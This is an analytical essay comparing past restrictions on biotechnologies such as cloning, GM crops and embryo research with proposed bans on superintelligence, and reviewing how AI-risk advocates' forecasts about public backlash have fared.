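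In 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence that existing GM foods were riskier to health than conventional ones. Similar findings had helped to ease restrictions on recombinant DNA research within a few years. Such findings did much less to ease restrictions on GM crops in Europe, where opponents also objected to corporate control of seeds and the loss of choice, which feeding trials could not address.

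### Dolly and the argument from disgust

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg cell with one from an adult ewe, so Dolly's genes were almost identical to that ewe's. They had tried this with 277 eggs, which produced 29 embryos and one lamb.

President Clinton quickly barred federal money for research on cloning humans, although the government was not funding any. In June his bioethics commission called an attempt to clone a person "morally unacceptable" for the time being and asked Congress to prohibit it for three to five years. The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence, by contrast, has no expiry date.

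The best-known opponent of cloning was Leon Kass, a doctor and philosopher at the University of Chicago. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) wrote that believers and atheists alike found cloning revolting, often without being able to explain why. He denied that this discredited their reaction. Few people, he argued, could fully justify their revulsion at incest between a father and his consenting adult daughter, yet nobody thinks worse of the revulsion for that. In such cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" (quoted in Econlib, 2009). He therefore thought the defenders of cloning had to prove their case. He also gave reasons to oppose cloning, mainly that it would turn children into things people make to order.

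But people have felt the same disgust at things they now accept, such as interracial marriage. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is another example. In 1971 Kass himself asked whether it amounted to unethical experiments on the unborn, and Spivak and colleagues list him among the scholars who wanted Congress to intervene. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and millions more have been born since.

Kass anticipated this reply. He quoted Dostoevsky's line "man gets used to everything—the beast!" and treated the fading of disgust as a moral loss, while his critics treat it as learning. Disgust cannot settle that disagreement, because the two sides disagree about whether disgust is reliable, so it makes sense to look at what happened to the people involved. IVF gave children to couples who badly wanted them, and the families have mostly done well, which is good evidence that the early revulsion was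 mistaken. Cloning faced a stronger objection that did not depend on disgust, since a method that fails 276 times in 277 would be a cruel way to make a person.

Congress never banned human cloning. Clinton could not find a sponsor for his bill, according to BioWorld's *Dolly, FDA Reform Keep Biotech In Congressional Spotlight*. Kass argued for a ban again in Kass and Callahan (2001), and the House passed bills to ban cloning that year and in 2003, but the Senate acted on neither. Spivak and colleagues think one likely reason was that lawmakers could not agree on whether a ban should cover embryos cloned only for research.

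By 2017, at least 45 countries and as many as 17 American states had banned human reproductive cloning. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, either there or in places without a ban. Hardly anybody wanted to, so this is little evidence of whether bans work against something that people do want.

### Embryo research and the power of the purse

The longest-lasting American restriction predates the announcement of Dolly. Since January 1996, Congress has attached the Dickey–Wicker Amendment to its annual spending bills. The amendment bars federal funding for creating human embryos for research, or for research that destroys them. Scientists may still do such work with non-federal money.

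This became a serious obstacle in 1998, when researchers first grew human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into almost any tissue, and obtaining them meant destroying an embryo. On 9 August 2001 President Bush allowed federal funding for work on stem-cell lines (cultures that keep renewing themselves), but only on lines that already existed. He also announced that Kass would head a new council on bioethics. Congress twice voted to widen the funding, and Bush vetoed both bills. President Obama lifted the limit in 2009, but Dickey–Wicker remained in force.

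It has lasted largely because it is part of a spending bill, so a president who wants to remove it has to veto the whole bill. Presidents rarely do that over a single scientific clause. Spivak and colleagues count 22 measures on stem cells that passed between 1998 and 2015, and 15 of them were spending bills of this kind.

Another restriction came about by accident. In 1979 a federal ethics board issued guidelines that required its approval for government-funded research on human IVF. The board then lost its funding to a new commission, and nobody replaced it. The guidelines stayed in force, so researchers still needed approval from a board that no longer existed. This blocked federally funded IVF research until 1993, without opponents of embryo research having to pass a law. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill also depends on a federal body, so it could persist in the same way if that body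 stopped operating.

### What religious groups asked for

In the summer of 1980, just after the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium, the National Council of Churches, the Synagogue Council of America and the US Catholic Conference wrote to President Carter about genetic engineering. They asked who should decide "how human good is best served" once people were engineering new forms of life (*Gene splicing*, The Christian Science Monitor).

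The covering letter of the President's Commission's report *Splicing Life* (1982) says that religious groups prompted the study, which Congress had not requested. The commissioners began by rejecting the claim that genetic engineering is wrong because it gives people godlike powers, according to Dissent's *Ethics of Splicing Life*. They took the groups' questions about oversight more seriously, and the NIH went on to hold public reviews of proposals for human gene therapy.

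The next appeal, in June 1983, was blunter. About 60 Christian leaders wanted Congress to prohibit any engineering of the human germline, meaning changes to eggs, sperm or embryos that later generations would inherit. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology, organised the appeal. The signers ranged from Jerry Falwell of the Moral Majority to Jim Wallis of the left-wing magazine *Sojourners*, according to Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* (1983). They argued that once people began such engineering there was "really no logical place to stop", as quoted in Hilts's *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* (1983).

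The range of names recalls the Statement on Superintelligence, which both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed. Congress passed no such law, and evangelicals still disagreed on the matter. At a meeting of Christian scientists and theologians a few years later, Lewis Bird of the Christian Medical Society warned against "unwarranted futuristic scenarios" that held back genetic technology, according to Christianity Today's *Should Christians Oppose Genetic Engineering*.

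But in December 2015, after Chinese researchers had edited human embryos, Congress used a spending bill to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any treatment that would alter the germline. It has kept renewing the provision. The religious leaders of 1983 got much of what they wanted 32 years later, but probably because a new technique had made germline editing a real prospect, and not because of their resolution.

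In May 1995 Rifkin helped to organise a third appeal, with the United Methodist Church. Around 180 religious leaders opposed patents on human genes and animals because they regarded living things as God's creations, not human inventions. The Patent Office kept granting them. The Supreme Court ruled out patents on natural human genes in 2013, but it relied on the ordinary principle that nobody can patent a product of nature.

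Religious objections had the most effect where they joined an existing political fight. Spivak and colleagues found 32 bills from 1977 to 1982 that mentioned IVF or something similar, and 30 were really about abortion. Opponents of abortion voted, gave money and monitored spending bills year after year. Objections to germline modification and animal patents had no comparable movement behind them.

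### Does religious belief change how people hear the facts?

Researchers have asked whether religious people know less about new technologies or weigh the same facts differently. Dominique Brossard, Dietram Scheufele and colleagues tested this in 2009 with an American survey about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. The more strongly people held religious beliefs, the less they supported public funding for it. Knowing more about nanotechnology was associated with support mainly among less religious people. The researchers concluded that religious beliefs shape how people interpret what they learn.

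In a related comparison of the United States and Europe, Scheufele's team found that people in more religious countries were less likely to call nanotechnology morally acceptable, after allowing for differences in school science results. Both studies are correlational, so something associated with religious belief, such as distrust of scientists, could explain part of the pattern.

GM crops also show that religious belief does not filter people's views of every technology. Americans are more religious than most Europeans, yet they ate GM food with little protest while Europeans rejected it. Religious belief seems to matter most when a technology touches embryos, heredity or what it means to be human. Superintelligence arguably belongs in that group, as Pope Leo's comparison with Babel suggests, but data centres probably do not. Nobody has shown that findings about nanotechnology apply to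 superintelligence or data centres.

### What made a restriction last?

| Case | Trigger | Main objectors | Official response | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | Scientists' letter, 1974 | Some biologists, activists and city councillors | NIH safety rules and local ordinances | Seven-month pause; strict rules until 1978–80 | No federal law; a large industry |
| GM crops, EU | Unlabelled imports after the beef scandal | Shoppers, environmental groups, several governments | No new approvals | 1998–2004 | Imports continue; farmers grow very little |
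| Human cloning, US | Dolly, 1997 | Most of the public | Federal funding ban; state bans | Since 1997 | No federal ban; no known clone |
| Embryonic stem cells, US | First human cells, 1998 | Mainly opponents of abortion | Federal money only for existing lines | 2001–2009; Dickey–Wicker since 1996 | Research continued with other money |

The amount of public alarm is a poor guide to how long research will be held up. In Cambridge, the debate drew television cameras and comparisons to Frankenstein, and the mayor wanted a total ban, but the city had a workable set of rules within a year. The accidental halt to federally funded IVF research caused no public alarm and lasted over a decade.

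Three other factors seem to matter more. Restrictions lasted when few people felt the loss, as with genetically modified food in Europe, where shoppers could still buy ordinary food. Recombinant DNA, by contrast, had the support of researchers, companies and eventually diabetics. Restrictions also lasted when they stayed in place unless somebody acted to end them, as Dickey–Wicker does in practice. And they lasted when people objected to a technology's aim or to who controlled it, because safety data could not resolve those objections. IVF shows that the first factor can outweigh the third. Many people objected to it on principle, but couples wanted children, and no American law banned the treatment.

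This pattern is weak evidence. A factor that has nothing to do with whether restrictions last, and is as likely to be present as absent in any given case, would still match the outcome in all four cases in the table one time in 16. Someone who considers ten such factors has about a 48% chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck. The cases are also famous ones, chosen partly because people fought over them, and technologies that governments restricted or left alone with little public attention might suggest the opposite. Whether a restriction lasted also depends on the measure, since a grain exporter could see Europe's moratorium as temporary while a seed company could see it as permanent.

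The factors have mixed implications for AI. Many people already use chatbots and would notice a ban, so broad restrictions on AI would probably meet the kind of resistance that Kennedy's bill did. A ban on superintelligence would take nothing away from those users, which makes it look more like a ban on cloning people. But hardly anybody wanted to clone people, whereas some of the world's richest companies want to build superintelligence, and President Trump has promised to encourage it.

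The government also has less leverage over AI companies than it had over biologists. The NIH could impose rules in 1976 because it funded so much of the research, whereas AI companies mostly fund their own. Biologists could also use weakened bacteria to study the danger on a small scale, and they found that they had overestimated it. AI researchers can test today's models, but they have no agreed way to find out safely what a superintelligent one would do.

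## What did advocates expect, and how did they plan for it?

Advocates have argued about how the public would react since at least 2003, when few people outside specialist mailing lists had heard of superintelligence. Some wanted a mass movement, while others preferred to persuade a small number of researchers and officials because they thought a movement would produce bad laws, antagonise the people building AI or start an arms race. After the warnings began to reach a wider public in 2023, several advocates wrote down what they expected to happen next, and some of their forecasts can now be checked against events.

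### An early case for a mass movement

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was one of the first to want a political movement. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had written that any regulations Congress enforced would probably be "completely unworkable". It trusted that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to make AI safe. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard replied that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He expected the most powerful AI to run on computers costing billions of dollars, which only corporations and governments could afford. He thought their AI would pursue profit or power, whatever the researchers wanted, and that only a "strong public movement" could get governments to make these owners serve everyone.

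Yudkowsky (2003) answered the next day that Hibbard had misunderstood the problem. Hibbard worried about whose values an AI would serve, while Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to give an AI any values reliably. He argued that a company trying to enrich itself by building an AI would accidentally destroy the world, including itself, and that officials could not tell from a design whether it was safe. Later that month he challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds. Hibbard (2003) replied that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, and that he did not claim to have all the answers. He also wrote a draft regulation at the institute's request.

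Hibbard and Yudkowsky were each right about something important. Large companies now own the most powerful systems, and they still cannot fully predict what their models have learned. Yudkowsky's side has since changed its mind about governments. MIRI now wants governments to enforce a worldwide ban by tracking hardware, which is the kind of specific regulation he challenged Hibbard to name. Such a ban is practical only because advanced AI needs the enormous computers Hibbard expected.

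Hibbard (2006), in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that the summit had no speaker in favour of regulation, and wrote that effective regulation needed a movement behind it like those for environmentalism or consumer safety. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse* (2008), he quoted a report of a talk by the geneticist Craig Venter, who blamed the troubles of genetically modified crops on too little openness and regulation, as well as on irrational opposition. Hibbard commented that the same logic applied to AI.

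### De Garis's forecast of war

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected far worse than bad laws. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he suggested that the question of who or what should be the dominant species on Earth could dominate 21st-century politics. By 2008 he had worked out a sequence of events, which he described in *The Artilect War*.

De Garis expected household robots to get cleverer every year and the debate to spread from engineers to the public. Political parties would form for and against building superintelligent machines. As alarm turned to panic, people would start assassinating the heads of AI companies and burning robot factories. The opponents would eventually start a war, because if they waited too long the machines would be able to defeat them. He expected the war to kill billions of people.

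He got that number by extending the trend in deaths from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million) to the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million). Three wars are far too few to support such a forecast, and no war since 1945 has continued the trend. His account of motive deserves more attention. Someone who believes that the last chance to prevent extinction is about to pass has a reason to act now, perhaps violently. The Center for Strategic and International Studies raised a similar concern in 2026 about people who lose faith in peaceful politics.

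### Would AI provoke people as stem cells did?

Before the Singularity Institute became MIRI around the end of 2012, participants in an online discussion wondered why newspapers wrote so much about stem cells and so little about rapid progress in AI. One of them attributed the difference to disgust, arguing that people react strongly to technologies that involve flesh, sex or children, and ignore a danger that is theoretical, unprecedented and hard to understand.

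Another participant said that *The Terminator* is not hard to understand, and predicted that the media would overreact as soon as credible people called AI a threat. The first participant replied that Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Bill Joy had already done so with little effect, because the public could not tell a serious warning from a false one, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism.

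The sceptic was right for more than a decade. Hawking repeated his warning in 2014 and Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar one in 2023, but neither caused anything like the reaction of September 2026. Even in 2026, widespread anger began with data centres, which people could see and hear. But disgust proved unnecessary, since Coxon's warning was highly abstract. The participants also overestimated the role of disgust in the stem cell case, where the limits on embryo research lasted mainly because of an organised movement against abortion.

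### Why many advocates preferred quiet persuasion

In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, doubted that a better-informed public would make wise decisions about something so complex, though he conceded that experts might do no better. He proposed instead to persuade a few important researchers to stop. He cited Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience, and Leo Szilard, who turned from physics to biology after seeing what atomic weapons could do. He argued that if a handful of people produce the main ideas in AI, changing their minds could delay it by years or decades.

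Muehlhauser also considered getting governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction. That might make superintelligence harder to build, but might equally start an arms race.

Hibbard replied that the environmental, civil rights and arms control movements had all had successes. But he thought slowing AI down was impossible, because companies, armies and politicians all had strong reasons to want AI, so he wanted a mass movement to make sure that everyone benefited from it. The man he was answering distrusted the public but still hoped AI could be delayed.

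Nick Bostrom gave two more reasons for caution. Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* quotes him as seeing "no prospect" of people giving up AI, which made a campaign to stop it look pointless. He wrote in *Letter from Utopia* that a hostile campaign could also backfire, because AI developers who felt vilified might band together and deny any risk to avoid helping their accusers.

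The plan to persuade a few researchers looks weak in hindsight. Rotblat is a poor example, since the Manhattan Project finished the bomb without him. AI now has many more capable researchers than it had in 2012, and even the July 2026 letter did not lead any company to stop. Bostrom's concern about developers has held up better as an argument for politeness, though what he feared did not happen. By September 2026 the heads of the AI labs were confirming the danger, and most denials came from investors and the White House.

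### Fear of crying wolf

The preference for quiet persuasion weakened after Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared a machine could end the world should at least consider trying to stop anyone from building it. Two open letters in 2023 then brought the subject to politicians and the press.

That year Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, worried that the campaign might have been "too successful too soon". He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 the public would have seen useful products and some familiar harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. People would remember it as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book about the collapse of industrial society. Worse, they would stop listening just as the real danger began.

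He advised advocates to admit that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and to avoid treating the public debate as won. He also wanted them to work with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms, partly because those researchers might soon look like the ones who had been right. Both groups already supported outside evaluation and legal liability for AI companies.

One reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if the worst dangers were 20 or 30 years off, so few people would conclude that the advocates had invented the problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. A gloomier reader thought that if AI brought large benefits and no disaster, the public would blame advocates for slowing it down. If it brought job losses and misinformation instead, the reader expected people to oppose it for those reasons, and the resulting rules might limit where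 companies could use AI without making the most capable systems any safer.

### Could moral stigma stop AI?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in May 2023 that a backlash could slow AI more than any law. He was responding to an essay competition that asked whether AI with general human abilities would exist by 2043. He thought most forecasters had considered how hard the engineering was but neglected the chance that the public would come to see AI research as evil.

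He expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to set off the outrage. Stigma would then spread by association, from researchers to their employers and from employers to anyone who did business with them. Miller identified four resources that the industry could lose:

- **Talent:** researchers used to high status would leave for cybersecurity or video games once friends and relatives began to shun them.
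- **Money:** investors would avoid AI as some now avoid tobacco and weapons, and a large company with a stigmatised AI division would have to sell it or watch its share price fall.
- **Suppliers:** chip makers, banks, landlords and law firms would refuse AI companies as customers.
- **Legal permission:** governments would find it easier to agree on a ban and enforce it, because ordinary people would report anyone who broke it.

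Miller's account of how stigma spreads is plausible, but his comparisons have problems. He thought stigma had made it fairly easy for governments to ban human cloning, but the US Congress never banned it. Stigmatizing AI would also require its users to condemn something they find helpful, and stigma in one country does little if researchers and investors in another do not share it.

One reader thought advocates could provoke the backlash by publicising the laboratories' stated aim of building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Miller agreed, but wanted enough stigma to pause AI for decades without getting anyone hurt. The reader doubted that anyone could control public anger so precisely, and thought people who commit violence should take the blame for it. The reader also thought that advocates who hold back for fear that a listener might turn violent leave the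 argument to companies that don't hold back.

### Bostrom on going too far

By late 2023 Bostrom, whose book had done much to spread the fear of superintelligence, still thought people were slightly too unconcerned. But he had begun to worry that alarm could become "like a big wrecking ball" and lead to a "social stampede" against AI, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom and AI Doomers Admit They're Going Too Far*. Longterm Wiki dates his interview with the website UnHerd to that November. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he thought it would be tragic if humanity never built superintelligence, and that a permanent halt had become possible, though still unlikely.

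In a 2026 paper on the best time to build superintelligence, Bostrom tried to calculate how much risk would be worth taking. He considered only people now alive, and reasoned that superintelligence might cure ageing. In his simplest case, people live about 40 more years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it if it goes well. If it kills everyone with probability *p*, building it raises the average remaining lifespan when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97%.

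This argument compares building superintelligence now with never building it, which is not the choice most advocates of delay have in mind. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. By the same reasoning, about that share of people would lose their chance of a much longer life if superintelligence were delayed by a year. The delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. Amodei, who thinks a year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk, could therefore accept Bostrom's premises and still want to wait.

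In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is within reach, then pause briefly before using it fully. He warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Longtermists would reject his premise. In their view, even a small reduction in risk could justify a long delay.

### What makes a society give up a technology?

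Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, looked for evidence that people can decline a valuable technology. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It also names possible cases not yet studied, including genetically modified crops and human genetic engineering.

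Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, thinks social norms did much to keep people from pursuing tempting technologies, especially where regulations backed those norms. Korzekwa roughly estimates that one form of geoengineering, spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, would bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, about a thousand times its cost. Yet opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments. Opponents say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments.

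A single scientist can greatly influence a small field. After Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, broke the taboo on geoengineering with a 2006 paper, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. Regulators have an incentive to refuse approval, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

Korzekwa acknowledges that AI is a harder case. Many researchers have already built careers on it, so it is late to make the subject taboo. Inspectors can recognise a half-built reactor, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. A norm that most companies obeyed might also not be enough, because one uncontrolled system could cause a global disaster.

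The biggest weakness, which Korzekwa also raises, is that hardly anyone could have profited from the gains in these cases. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with every other country, and a drug company that finished its trials a month or two sooner might have sold no more vaccine. AI companies, by contrast, can charge their customers. The cases are therefore good evidence that societies sometimes give up enormous benefits, but much weaker evidence that companies will give up enormous profits.

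### Heninger's warning from environmentalism

Jeffrey Heninger, who researched those cases, next looked at environmentalism, the movement Hibbard had wanted AI advocates to copy. In *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, Heninger (2024) finds the split between the parties surprising given earlier opinion polls. *Environmentalism's Partisanship* summarises his explanation. Environmentalism was popular before it was partisan. In the 1980s and early 1990s, climate scientists and environmentalists allied with Democratic politicians and neglected Republicans who were still willing to listen. Fossil fuel companies then allied with the Republicans. The split did not make environmentalism more popular, and it made the movement less effective.

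He thinks two badly designed proposals helped the opposition. One was a 1993 energy tax that exempted favoured industries and did not specifically target greenhouse gases. The other was the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that the Clinton administration accepted in 1997 although the Senate had already unanimously opposed its terms.

Heninger compared AI safety in 2024 to climate change in the 1980s, when most people had not yet taken a side. He advised advocates to find allies in both parties and to keep trying even after the issue became partisan. He also advised them to avoid taking positions on unrelated subjects, because fewer people agree with a movement that takes many positions, and to draft laws carefully, because a bad bill gives opponents something to unite against. He recommended working on local issues, on which politicians do not always follow their national parties.

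*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* agrees that the split happened but does not accept that Heninger has explained it. The reviewer says Heninger rules out other explanations and then assumes that the remaining one is true, with little direct evidence that environmentalists could have won over Republicans in the early 1990s. A clash may instead have been unavoidable once climate policy threatened a powerful industry's profits. That would also explain why the split began in the 1990s, when the first expensive proposals appeared.

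The two explanations have different implications for AI advocates. If Heninger is right, advocates can largely prevent a partisan split by choosing their allies well. If the reviewer's alternative is right, any proposal that would cost AI companies a lot of money will draw well-funded opposition, whoever supports it.

### From elites to the general public

Some groups have since turned from elite institutions to a mass audience. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute have paid popular online creators for videos, and worried viewers have a specific proposal to support in ControlAI's bill in the British Parliament.

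Advocates also had to decide whether to welcome people who disliked AI for other reasons. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* argues that a populist movement is coming anyway, so reformers and grassroots activists should work together even where their ideologies clash. On the American right alone, critics' concerns about AI include copyright, child protection, unemployment and theology, as well as existential risk, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

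One advocate who favoured using this discontent argued that public opinion is much better at stopping things than at starting them. Unpopularity would encourage whistleblowers, who could expect a friendly reception, and push companies into promises that critics could later hold them to. It would also cause trouble for AI companies in city councils and state legislatures, even when particular bills failed. The advocate thought the main obstacle was that few people cared much about AI, and recommended talking about jobs and surveillance as well as extinction.

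A reader objected that uninformed attacks on AI, especially on AI art, had annoyed people into joining the accelerationists. The author replied that the main accelerationist forum on Reddit had only about 13,000 members, too few to suggest that many people were reacting this way. Many opponents of AI believe that companies invented superintelligence to sell their products, which is the opposite of what advocates want them to think.

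### Did the warnings speed AI up?

The harshest criticism of the strategy came from outside the movement. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that the advocates helped create the companies they now fear. Peter Thiel, an early donor to the Singularity Institute, met a founder of DeepMind at one of the institute's events and became the company's first investor. Jaan Tallinn also invested. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI months later. In 2013, Landau-Taylor had asked two leading advocates whether publicity might accelerate AI. He recalls that both knew the argument, but neither explained why the benefits of publicity would outweigh that risk.

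He expected lobbying to repeat the mistake. He predicted that a government convinced of AI's power would go beyond regulating it and develop it for military use, with the same researchers. He also doubted that delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse and will handle the problem less well in ten years than they would today. He would rather repair those institutions first.

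Commenters on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* complained that the essay treated many different groups as one movement, and thought its remarks on forecasting were poor. Its history is better than its forecasting, with good evidence that warnings attracted some of the people who built advanced AI. It has much less evidence on how long advanced AI would have taken without them, and other technology companies were also investing in the field. Its plan to repair institutions depends on AI arriving slowly, and AI progress since January 2025 has made that much harder to count on.

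### How have the forecasts fared?

The table counts some forecasts as untested because their conditions have not been met or their dates are decades away.

| Forecast | Made by | Score by December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The media overreact as soon as credible people call AI a threat | Participant in an online discussion, before 2013 | Wrong | Warnings in 2014 caused no mass alarm |
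| People attack the heads of AI companies | De Garis, 2008 | Borne out, on a small scale | The firebombing of Altman's home |
| War over superintelligence kills billions | De Garis, 2008 | Untested | He expected it late in the century |
| The alarm of 2023 looks silly by 2028 if dangerous AI is slow to arrive | Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023 | Untested | Concern is higher than in 2023 |
| A public backlash against AI before 2043 | Miller, 2023 | Borne out | Majority opposition to data centres |
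| Stigma cuts off talent, money and suppliers | Miller, 2023 | Untested | No general loss of any of them so far |
| The public will support concrete limits on AI | Korzekwa, 2023 | Borne out | 86% want independent safety standards |
| A permanent halt is possible but unlikely | Bostrom, 2023 | Untested | One bill for a permanent ban, still in committee |
| Local issues produce alliances across party lines | Heninger, 2024 | Borne out | Opposition to data centres in both parties |
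| Lobbying leads the US government to develop AI for military use | Landau-Taylor, 2025 | Untested | The president rejected the advocates' warnings |

Miller deserves only modest credit for predicting a backlash, since he allowed twenty years for it and listed many possible causes. He expected outrage over jobs, sex and violence, but not over electricity bills. The industry has not run short of money either, as Anthropic's huge funding round showed. It is closer to running short of places to build. The advocate who wanted to use AI's unpopularity came closer than Miller did, having noticed early protests against data centres in Northern Virginia.

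Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear came partly true for a while in late 2025, when advocates were on the defensive. Since then, the reader who expected AI to keep impressing people has been closer to right. But Steven Pinker's remark that 2027 was only weeks away shows how easily critics can use a scenario's date against its authors, as Ó hÉigeartaigh expected. The reader who predicted opposition over everyday harms, with little effect on the most dangerous systems, described the fights over data centres fairly well.

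Landau-Taylor's forecast is the hardest to judge. The Super Intelligence Force, led by an intelligence chief with a Pentagon official as a vice chair, looks something like what he predicted. But the advocates are unlikely to have persuaded Trump, who already wanted faster AI before September and called the danger a hoax. Private companies also still do most of the AI work.

Events since 2024 are also some evidence against Heninger's belief that advocates can prevent a partisan split. Advocates sought conservative allies, including evangelical leaders and the activists of Humans First, but President Trump attacked them anyway. Disagreement between the parties over AI was already growing by then. Several Republicans in Congress continued to call for action after Trump's posts, though, and there might have been fewer without those alliances.

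### What changed after September 2026?

After September, some advocates became more specific about what they wanted. Hinton's group wanted companies to report the share of research that AI leads. Regulators could check that figure, so the proposal partly meets the challenge Yudkowsky set Hibbard in 2003. Amodei's November plan was also much more detailed than his September appeal.

Effective altruists, who had long worked mainly through research, grants and private conversations, also started to defend themselves more openly. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism welcomed the attention. Heninger would recognise a risk in this approach, because a movement that defends all its causes at once gives people more to disagree with.

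Representative Casar's idea of a shorter bill against self-improving AI fits Heninger's advice to draft carefully and find allies in both parties. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and a Republican sponsor for the shorter bill would be some evidence that advocates can still keep the issue from dividing the parties. If no Republican will sponsor even a narrow ban, that would support the reviewer's explanation that an industry with enough at stake will find a party to defend it.
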